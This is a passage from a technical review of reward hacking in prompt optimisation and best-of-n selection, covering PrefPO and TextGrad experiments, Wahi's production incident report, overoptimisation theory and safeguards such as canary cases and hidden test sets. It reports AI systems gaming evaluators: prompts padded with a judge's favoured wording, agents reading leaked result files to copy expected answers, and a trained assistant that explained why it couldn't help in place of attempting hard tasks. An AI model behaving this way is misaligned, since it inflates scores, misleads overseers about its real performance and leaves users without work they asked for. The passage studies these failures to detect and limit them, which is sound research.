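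Singhal and colleagues compared PrefPO with TextGrad on IFEval-Hard, which contains 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. Each method ran for 15 rounds per request. The researchers then ran every candidate prompt 20 times, checked the outputs with a program, and kept the first prompt to pass every time or, if none did, the one with the highest pass rate. The judge therefore guided PrefPO's search but did not choose the final prompt.

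They use "prompt hacking" for changes that game the evaluation criteria in undesirable ways. In one example, TextGrad changed a requirement of "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other rewrites cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original request allowed.

A response with 65 sentences meets the requirement of at least 50, so the 65-sentence prompt does not exploit an error in the checking program. Aiming higher leaves room for GPT-4o to miscount, but the user gets a longer and more rigid response than requested. Whether this is reward hacking depends on whether the response is any worse. Singhal and colleagues evaluated pass rates and the prompts themselves, but not the quality of the responses.

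One task was to write a poem set in a coffee shop that ended with the line "Is there anything else I can help with?" TextGrad's prompt grew to 4,002 characters and, to protect the last line, banned quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions, possessives and accented letters throughout the poem. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters. Both passed every check, so the extra restrictions limited what the poem could contain without improving on the shorter prompt's results.

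Singhal and colleagues counted such cases by having GPT-4.1 examine each prompt three times and taking the majority verdict. PrefPO-Minimal, in the table below, is a version in which the rewriting model is instructed to make as few changes as possible.

| | Flagged as hacking | Requests passed in all 20 runs | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
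| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

The detector also flagged 12.8% of the original, unaltered prompts. If these are all false alarms, and the detector catches every real case and wrongly flags the same share of rewritten prompts that don't hack the reward, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. But long prompts full of rules may cause more false alarms than short ones, which would inflate TextGrad's figure.

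The three verdicts were unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's. This agreement measures how consistent GPT-4.1 is, and the model can make the same mistake three times. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that only a language model judged hacking, and they call for larger human studies. They built both the detector and the method that did better on it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The gap is large enough that the two methods probably do differ, but the exact rates are unreliable.

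The PrefPO paper suggests that comparing two outputs is easier than giving an absolute score and leads to more cautious edits. PrefPO also revises only the losing prompt in each round, so changes build up more slowly. A simpler factor may be that it instructs the rewriting model to keep "the core task exactly the same".

A second experiment gives better evidence about learned judges, though Singhal and colleagues did not design it to test for hacking. They ran PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, with and without the correct answers to the training questions. Without the answers, a frozen judge, GPT-5, guided the search by choosing which set of responses was better. Accuracy on test questions provides an independent evaluation.

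GPT-4o averaged 71.3% accuracy with a plain prompt, 83.9% with prompts found without the training answers, and 87.5% with prompts found using them. Accuracy rose on all nine tasks even without the answers. The judge was least helpful on a task about ambiguous pronouns, where accuracy reached 67.7% without the answers and 81.8% with them. Adding training questions without answers did not help on that task, probably because the judge did not reliably pick the better responses.

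So optimising against a judge does not always harm the task. However, the search lasted only 15 rounds, and one of its starting prompts told the model to think step by step, which probably accounts for part of the gain. PrefPO's standard procedure also selects the final prompt by accuracy on a labelled validation set when there is one. If the runs without training answers did this, it would have removed prompts that scored well with the judge but gave wrong answers.

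### Prompt search against weight training

Weight training can change a model's behaviour in more ways than a prompt can, so one might expect it to find more exploits. Biddulph and Carroll compare the two methods most directly, because they applied both to the same flawed rewards. In two of their three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA examples of the trained model's behaviour narrowed the gap, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. A prompt could therefore express some of what the model had learned through weight training, although the rewriting model had not found it alone.

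In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They built 72 simulated settings with written rules, such as airline ticket conditions or drug patent law, and rewarded a model for plans that scored well under the rules. Another language model, Gemini-3-flash, translated each plan into actions, worked out the consequences and calculated the score. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, and the search continued.

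In a social-media setting, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as the best result from IterPrompt, a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged (about 18,000 against 720). This ratio comes from one example and is a poor measure of how many more loopholes training finds. The scoring rules include one point for every 1,000 simulated views, so a plan that reaches more people can multiply its score without using any new loophole. IterPrompt's prompt also changes only as the list of new rules grows, so it doesn't search for better wording.

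A better measure is recall, the share of known loopholes that each method found in the same number of attempts. The historical settings use real regulations with later amendments removed. The synthetic settings contain planted loopholes, and the fictional ones move those loopholes to invented worlds.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
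| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| IterPrompt | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |

EvoPrompt is the closest of these baselines to prompt search. It keeps a population of candidates, which a language model combines and alters. It found fewer loopholes than reinforcement learning under the historical rules, about as many under the synthetic ones, and more under the fictional ones. Recall alone may overstate its performance, because a language model that Liu and colleagues used to rate the plans scored EvoPrompt's as less specific and less feasible. Still, weight training has no general advantage close to 25-fold in these experiments.

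The loopholes were also in the rules, not in the simulator's judgement. In a sample, people accepted 89.8% of the simulator's readings of the plans, and the trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. The experiment therefore shows how well each method exploits badly written rules, but gives little evidence of which is better at finding a classifier's errors.

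Wahi uses a small calculation to explain why neither weight training nor prompting need always be more dangerous. He imagines a model with five possible outputs and a scorer that overrates some of them. The optimiser that represents weight training can move probability freely among the outputs, while the one that represents prompting can move it only along a fixed direction and by a limited amount. The average true quality starts at 0.31, and the table shows it at the strongest optimisation setting. The 0.09 in the table follows from his formula, and he reports the other values.

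| Where the scorer's main error lies | Free optimiser | Limited optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| On outputs that are rare at the start | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| On the most common output | 0.09 | 0.04 |

When the errors are on rare outputs, the limited optimiser can't concentrate on them, so it ends with better outputs. When the main error is on an output the model already gives half the time, a small change is enough to exploit it, and the limited optimiser does slightly worse. These results come from formulas applied to invented numbers, not from simulations of real training.

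Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks while using up to 35 times fewer runs. Wahi cites a 2026 paper by Chang and Chen in which a simpler form of prompt search was competitive with the same reinforcement-learning method, though which was better depended on the task. These results concern performance, but a method that needs fewer runs to find useful strategies might also need fewer to find exploits.

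*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to use GEPA to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, endorse users' actions in the same cases as people do. After about 8,000 scoring calls, GEPA had not found any instruction that improved on the original, so the prompt stayed the same. Reward hacking could not occur in this run because the search never raised the proxy score.

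### Can people catch an exploit by reading the prompt?

The case for readability is that the task model's weights stay fixed, so any new behaviour must come from the prompt. Each search produces one final prompt, which people can inspect before using it. Wahi adds that people can compare versions of a prompt and return to an earlier one. This is all harder when a change is spread over billions of weights.

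The argument does not cover behaviour that the model already had. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the requested self-criticism even before optimisation, so the search did not need to add an instruction to omit it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the request for criticism before they could study the exploit. A prompt that doesn't mention an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't hacking, especially if nobody has measured the model's behaviour with the starting prompt.

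A readable instruction can also have effects that are not obvious from its text. In a few cases, Biddulph and Carroll's editing model removed the main description of the exploit, but the remaining phrases still led the task model to hack, though less often. Wahi notes more generally that one line can change behaviour a lot while a long addition changes little. Biddulph and Carroll reply that a careful person could probably notice the odd phrases and ask what they were for. That seems reasonable for a short prompt and a known exploit, but Biddulph and Carroll knew which flaw to look for because they had planted it.

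Long prompts are harder to inspect. TextGrad's prompts for the BIG-Bench Hard tasks reached about 10,000 characters, and a restriction that looks harmless alone may matter in combination with others. Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that do not contribute to the reward. This should make exploits easier to find, because it removes irrelevant text and keeps the instructions that raise the reward.

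Readers may also disagree with one another. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. Their agreement was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a reason not to rely on a single reviewer's impression, although the raters were not looking for exploits.

Exploits are hardest to catch by reading when they look like ordinary good advice. An instruction to treat trusting users differently is easy to recognize as a problem, but an instruction to sound confident looks harmless unless the reader knows that the grader penalizes admissions of doubt. Advice on vocabulary can look just as harmless. In a production system that Wahi describes, a prompt raised its score by adopting the judge's preferred terms.

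## A production report: a prompt that adopted the judge's wording

The case of a prompt that adopted the judge's preferred terms comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 preprint. Wahi describes months of running automatic prompt search on production systems that reviewed contracts, checked compliance and assessed code. He recorded failures he met while pursuing other goals, so the evidence is observational.

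In the contract work, the task model is an agent that reads a contract, flags clauses that break a set of policies, and explains each flag. Each test case has an expected answer. A language-model judge compares the agent's explanation with a reference explanation. The rationale-alignment pass rate is the share of explanations the judge accepts.

The search improves the agent's prompt in rounds. One language model diagnoses the agent's failures, and a second drafts a change to the prompt. A third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft and can send it back, for up to three attempts. A separate orchestrator applies the change and reruns the tests. All the models, including the judge and the agent, belong to one proprietary family.

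### The judge's preferred vocabulary

The rationale-alignment judge sometimes rejected sound explanations. In one case, the agent and the reference agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reference's reason was that a services agreement was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

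The search exploited this sensitivity to wording by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the judge's favoured terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the agent's precision (the share of flagged defects that are real) did not change.

The wording of an explanation can't affect precision, which depends only on what the agent flags. Precision is therefore a good check on whether the agent became more accurate, but a poor one on its explanations. Wahi calls the whole gain "lexical camouflage". However, the judge had been failing some correct explanations, so 23.1% was probably too low, and some of the explanations that passed later may have been sound all along. Settling this would require people to compare explanations written under the two prompts, which Wahi does not report.

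He also doesn't say how many cases there were. Both percentages can describe the same set of explanations only if it contained at least 65, and most of his test suites had fewer than 20 cases. The set may have been unusually large, the figures may combine several suites, or the judge may have scored a different number of explanations each time. The rise is too large to dismiss as noise in a set of 65, but its exact size means little without the counts.

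### Leaked answers and wrong labels

Wahi's highest scores came from agents copying the expected answers, not from an error by the judge. In early runs, the agents could read files, and their working folders still held results from previous evaluations. The agents learned to list the folder, open a results file and copy out the expected answer for the current case. These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. With the old files deleted and the file tools removed, the score was 68.1%, or 32 cases.

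Scores on five smaller suites also fell, from 100% to between 35.3% and 88.9% in the clean runs. The differences may slightly overstate the effect of copying, because the clean runs also took away the agents' tools. In one tool-free baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open.

A mistake in the test suite exposed the copying. One of the 47 cases required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest agent could score at most 46 out of 47.

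In another incident, the labels were wrong. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in the metadata. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the flag as a false alarm. To fix this supposed error, the search deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. The score improved and the agent became worse at its job, though Wahi gives no figures for either change.

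The search also exploited a program error while tuning the prompt of a judge that scored code. The rewriting model replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then produced text that the evaluation program could not read. The program silently recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These constant scores were closer on average to the reference scores than the original judge's frequent 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the prompt with no rubric.

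| Incident | What raised the score | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble in the judge's vocabulary | The judge's preference for certain phrases | Error in a learned scorer |
| Perfect score on the contract cases | Old results in the agent's working folder | Leaked labels |
| Deleted tax rules | A bad contract labelled as compliant | Wrong label |
| Emptied rubric | A default score for unreadable replies | Program error |

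Only the first incident shows a search exploiting a learned scorer. A perfect judge would not have prevented the other three. Wahi also lists mistakes that the judges made when no search was exploiting them. A code judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. A search could exploit such a preference to get higher scores for bad code, but Wahi does not report a case of this.

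### Checks before and after each change

In response, Wahi stopped treating a model's approval as final. Before the Teacher sees a proposed change, the orchestrator applies four fixed checks. It rejects a change that adds more than one example, or that edits more than two instructions (five if the diagnosing model has called for a restructuring). It also rejects text that tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands. Finally, it checks that the new prompt still loads correctly and specifies the same output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection.

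If a change passes the fixed checks, the Teacher judges whether it states a general rule or memorises particular cases. The orchestrator then reruns the tests and reverses the change if the score falls. Running the tests last also saves money. In one run with 100 cases, the fixed checks cost almost nothing, the models that diagnosed, drafted and reviewed changes used about 15,000 tokens, and the evaluation used about 45 million.

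Another safeguard is to set aside test cases at the start and hide them from the models that write and review changes. The orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on these cases, so individual failures can't guide the search. In the 100-case run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this his only defensible evidence of generalisation. These gains were nine more correct answers on the visible cases and two on the hidden ones, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case. Other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

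Wahi also turned the impossible full-stop case into a deliberate safeguard. He adds a canary case to a suite, whose expected answer no honest analysis could produce. A perfect score triggers a check for leaked answers. A canary can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated, but an agent that copied some answers and failed the canary would go undetected.

Over about 50 rounds on ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals.

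| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Score fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Change added too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The six reversals show the Teacher's limits, because it had approved all six changes, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The two rejections for too many examples may have stopped harmless changes, because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples while the fixed check allowed only one. The placeholder entry is a more doubtful success, because Wahi counts it among the changes that his checks stopped but writes elsewhere that the automatic selection step promoted the emptied prompt and only a human audit caught it.

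None of the 13 entries describes the prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary, and the automatic checks would probably have let it through. An instruction to add a preamble can fit within the edit limit without including an example, using a tool or changing the output format. The hidden cases offer little protection if the same judge scores them, as with GEPA's selection set. A pass rate of 80% would not trigger a canary check either. The remaining check is the Teacher, another language model, which would have to recognise the preamble as empty. Wahi acknowledges that the Teacher has the usual weaknesses of a judge, and that each rejection gives the drafting model more information about what the Teacher will accept.

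### Six rounds of work on a judge's prompt

An alternative is to repair the judge. Wahi tried this with the code-quality judge, a different judge from the one in the vocabulary case. He measured how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores for 54 repositories, and its mean error on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
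| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of new instructions produced no improvement in exact matches. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric's wording alone and had the judge write its explanation before its score. He suggests that a judge that gives the score first then produces reasons to fit it. A model may ignore the rubric's text, but a fixed output order prevents it from choosing the score first.

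The explanation is plausible, but the gain is small. Wahi reports an improvement of 9.3 percentage points from round 5, the worst round, to round 6. The gain over the original rubric is 5.6 points, or three repositories, from a single run.

The reference scores are also weaker than they appear, because human experts scored only 15 of the 54 repositories and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The judge may therefore have come to agree more closely with that model. If the 15 directories in the earlier example of an overfitted judge were the ones with human scores, part of the drop in agreement on the full suite could come from the change of scorer.

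Wahi did not test whether the reordered judge was harder for a prompt search to exploit. Agreement on ordinary code does not show that it was, because a search selects for the unusual outputs that the judge gets wrong.

### What one author's incidents can establish

The preprint has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. It covers one organisation's internal systems, which outsiders can't inspect, so they can't reproduce the numbers. Wahi chose which incidents to report, and he warns against using his list to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. Most results come from one run on a small suite. The text also contains errors that a reviewer might have caught, such as giving the number of kinds of failure as eleven and then listing twelve.

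The lack of a control group matters most for the safeguards. Wahi did not run the same searches with and without them, so the 13 interventions don't show how much the safeguards improved the final prompts. The vocabulary case depends less on a control because the judge's score rose when the search changed the prompt, while precision stayed the same. If the figures are accurate, this one case shows that this kind of exploit can arise in practice. In his later mathematical framework, Wahi likewise treats the incidents as evidence of exploitation and lost capability, not as a controlled estimate of how hacking develops during a search.

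Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure under controlled conditions in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents build a library of skills and discard those that fail. To isolate the effect of bias, the researchers added known errors to a reward computed by fixed rules. They found that a biased judge can stop the agents from discarding bad skills. This supports Wahi's broader claim that a judge's errors can accumulate in a system that acts on its verdicts, but the study doesn't test his vocabulary exploit.

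### Other deployed systems

No other public first-hand account appears to describe a prompt search that gamed a learned judge in a deployed system. The closest parallel is *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026), which describes Dropbox's search for better prompts for a workplace chat agent. Language-model judges, which the team had first calibrated against human ratings, scored the agent's answers. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. Answers also became 9.8% shorter, so the search did not simply raise the judges' scores by making answers longer.

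Jumani and Meyerzon report no gaming, but they don't describe a separate human assessment of the new prompt's answers. If the same judges measured the gains, a prompt that exploited them would look like an improvement. The company limited most changes to small, targeted edits and checked the prompts' structure and length automatically.

An earlier Dropbox project produced odd prompts even though its reward used no learned scorer. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes using human ratings to tune a judge of search results. The prompt search copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training examples into the prompt, which raised the training score but did not help on new examples. This copying was overfitting rather than an exploit of a judge. Some candidate prompts also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. The team added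 instructions forbidding both the copying and the scale changes.

Wang (2026), in *Optimizing GEPA for production*, found a similar problem at Decagon, a company that sells customer-service agents. Prompts for a classifier with known labels were 75% longer and performed 2% worse when the search used 500 examples instead of 50.

Clear industry reports of models gaming a judge come from training model weights. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes training an assistant for merchants with rewards from language-model judges and fixed validators. The model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. When a merchant asked for customers whose status was "enabled", the model searched for a customer tag containing that word instead of using the account-status field. Shopify updated both the judges and the validators to detect these behaviours.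 The validators' accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

A prompt could easily contain either of Shopify's exploits, since both are simple instructions in plain English. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) describes a precaution against another simple exploit, copying from the input. Its system trains a model to turn a person's profile into a job-search query, with a language-model judge supplying the reward. A fixed check detects runs of six words copied from the profile, and a stricter judge, not used in the training reward, evaluates the results.

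## Limits on the search and independent checks: theory and trials

The job-search system's stricter judge stays outside the reward and checks the result. Such a check can reveal that the search has found an error in the scorer. A designer can also limit how far the search may change the task model's behaviour, which leaves the search less room to find such errors. Both defences work with any reward formula, including margin rewards.

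### What a limit on behaviour guarantees

Wahi measures how much a scorer overrates a system by the proxy gap, which is the average proxy score minus the average true reward:

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the task model's behaviour under a given prompt, meaning the probability of each output for each input, and $\pi_0$ is its behaviour under the starting prompt. Both scores have to be on the same scale, such as 0 to 1. Suppose that the scorer's error on any single output always lies within a range of width $M$. Then

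$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{2}}$$

The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs. Changing the prompt can shift the average error by at most $M$ times this distance, and by Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

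If the scorer's errors range from −0.1 to +0.3, $M$ is 0.4, and a KL divergence of 0.08 (in natural logarithms) limits the change in the gap to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. At a KL divergence of 2, the square root reaches 1 and the limit is $M$. The average error can never change by more than $M$, so the bound adds no information at or above that divergence. The bound also covers only the change from the starting prompt. If the scores were too high before the search, they can stay too high. The true reward can also fall while the change in the gap stays within the limit.

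Best-of-n selection comes with a limit on KL divergence that depends only on the number of samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact divergence. Substituting it into Wahi's bound gives these limits:

| Samples drawn | KL divergence at most | Change in proxy gap at most |
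|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 $M$ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 $M$ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 $M$ |
| 32 | 2.50 | $M$ |

The guarantee is already empty at n = 32, the number that RLPrompt drew for style transfer.

The actual divergence can be much lower than the formula's value. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model produces each of two outputs half the time, and one of them scores higher. However many samples the program draws, it can at most return the higher-scoring output every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain duplicates, as with long texts.

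When a system optimises a prompt and then selects among the outputs, the best-of-n bound covers only the distance from the optimised prompt's behaviour, not from the original prompt's. Wahi points out that the KL divergences of the two stages do not simply add up.

### Why a cap on edits gives no such guarantee

A cap on prompt length leaves the search with a finite number of prompts, but it does not put a useful number on the KL divergence. Suppose an instruction tells a model to answer "yes" if a clause breaks a policy, and the model does so with 95% probability for a certain clause. Inserting the single word "not" might reduce this to 5%. The divergence on that clause is then

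$$0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.65$$

which is more than best-of-32 selection allows.

Edit limits like those in Wahi's production system also have gaps, because one edit can replace a large block of text and small edits accumulate over many rounds. Wahi still considers them useful because they make each change easier to review and restrict how much evaluation material one round can copy into the prompt. He recommends recording the prompt's total length, added examples and cumulative change, and measuring behaviour on a separate set of inputs. Measuring KL divergence directly requires output probabilities, which a commercial interface may not provide.

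Even an exact limit on KL divergence does not establish which of two searches is more dangerous. Wahi shows this with a model that has three possible outputs, all with a true reward of zero. The scorer wrongly gives output 2 a reward of 1.

| Behaviour | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from start | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Far alternative | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
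| Near alternative | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

If a search can choose between the start and the far alternative, its largest possible gap is 0.33, the same as at the start. With the near alternative in place of the far one, the largest gap rises to 0.40, so the worst case is smaller for the search that can move about twenty times as far in KL divergence. The near alternative raises the gap by 0.067, close to the maximum of 0.082 under the bound at this distance, because all the probability it moves goes to the overrated output.

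The example proves that distance alone cannot rank searches by risk. It does not show task quality falling, since the true reward is zero throughout. If one search can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible gap must be at least as large, so the two can be ranked. But this ranking is based on what each search could reach, and a search with more options may never find the worst one.

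### How true quality rises and then falls

Wahi's model with five possible outputs shows how best-of-n selection can help at first and then do harm. The best output has a true reward of 0.90, a proxy score of 0.80 and a probability of 0.16. The rarest output has a true reward of 0.10 but the highest proxy score, 1.00, and appears once in 200 samples. Wahi reports the peak and the end of the true-reward curve, and the other values below follow from his formula.

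| Samples drawn | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The program returns the rarest output whenever it appears among the samples. The chance of this is 4% with 8 samples, 39% with 100 and over 99% with 1,000. With 100 samples, the system does worse than with no selection, although the proxy score has risen at every step.

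Wahi did not run a language model for any of these results. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used GPT-3 models that are long out of date. Human ratings were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller models, both by reinforcement learning on its weights and by best-of-n selection.

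The true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, so all the improvement is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

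Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same effect, so a KL budget that suits one method does not carry over to another. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not improve the true reward at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

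The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model's weights directly on preference data, and used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too. Correcting for response length changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

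More recent work relates the useful amount of optimisation to the scorer's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scorer learns from $T$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The improvement in true reward is then at most

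$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1 + 2pT)\}}$$

The KL term limits how far any selection can shift the average, however accurate the scorer is. The data term arises because $T$ comparisons cover at most $2T$ responses and provide no information about the rest. Once the KL divergence exceeds the data term, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. Doubling the data extends the useful KL divergence by only about 0.69. If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data ceiling by 37%.

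Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each scorer, they recorded the highest true reward at any n. With the smallest scorer and noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm of $T$ explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results do not distinguish between those two forms. Growth in proportion to $T$ explained only 57.1%. The results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with idealised reinforcement learning, calculated by reweighting the same responses. They did not train a language model against the scorers or search over prompts.

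A classifier trained on little data can support only limited optimisation in prompt search. RLPrompt's Shakespeare classifier was trained on 100 labelled sentences per style. The formula is for comparisons, so it does not apply directly, but the same reasoning suggests that a long search against such a classifier soon stops finding prompts that improve style.

### Choosing when to stop

When quality rises and then falls during a search, the best point to stop is the peak, but the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is because it keeps rising afterward. In Wahi's five-output example, quality falls most steeply while the proxy score is above 0.8. A rule that stops the search when the proxy score levels off would stop far too late.

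Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the peak with a second, trusted measure of quality. They call it the hacking threshold, the setting beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward while the proxy score and the KL divergence still increase. For best-of-n selection and some related methods, they proved that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four possibilities:

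- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls, which is the usual picture of reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls throughout, so any selection does harm.

Wahi's scorer that overrates the most common output produces the last of these. Drawing just two samples lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

Because there is at most one turning point, a program can find the best setting efficiently. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with proxy scores and true rewards and calculates the setting with the highest average true reward. For best-of-n, this setting is the number of samples. For soft best-of-n, it is a number $\lambda$ that controls how strongly the choice depends on the scores. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its proxy score. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5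 and $\lambda = 5$, the probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%, whereas ordinary best-of-n would always pick the first candidate. Softer selection does less damage when the top score is wrong, but it loses some of the benefit when that score is right.

Khalaf and colleagues report that this tuning reduced reward hacking in their experiments, all of which concerned selection. The theorem does not apply to prompt search, because increasing n shifts probability towards higher proxy scores in an orderly way, while a rewritten prompt can differ from the last in any way. True quality could fall for two rounds and then reach a new high, so stopping at the first drop could miss a better prompt. Saving every candidate and choosing afterwards by the trusted measure is safer.

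RLPrompt does this for labelled tasks by keeping the prompts with the best validation accuracy. Style transfer has no labels, so someone has to supply the trusted measure and apply it to enough examples. If people approve 70 out of 100 outputs, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 points between two prompts could easily go unnoticed.

### Several scorers instead of one

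If scorers make different mistakes, an output that exploits one scorer should get a lower score from the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models built on T5, a language model from 2019. At each of three model sizes, they trained five copies of T5 from scratch, differing only in random seed. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each size. The tasks were summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant and summarising news articles faithfully.

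On ordinary test data, the 25 scorers were almost equally accurate. At the smallest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when each scorer picked the best of 16 outputs, two scorers built on different copies of T5 disagreed more than half the time on the summarisation and assistant tasks. Scorers built on the same copy rated each other's choices higher than scorers built on different copies did. Optimising a language model against one scorer increased the disagreement further, because the outputs moved away from the text on which the scorers had learned to agree.

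An ensemble combines several scores into one, and the method it uses can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose five scorers each rate an honest answer 0.7. One of them mistakenly rates a misleading answer 2.3, while the other four rate it 0.4.

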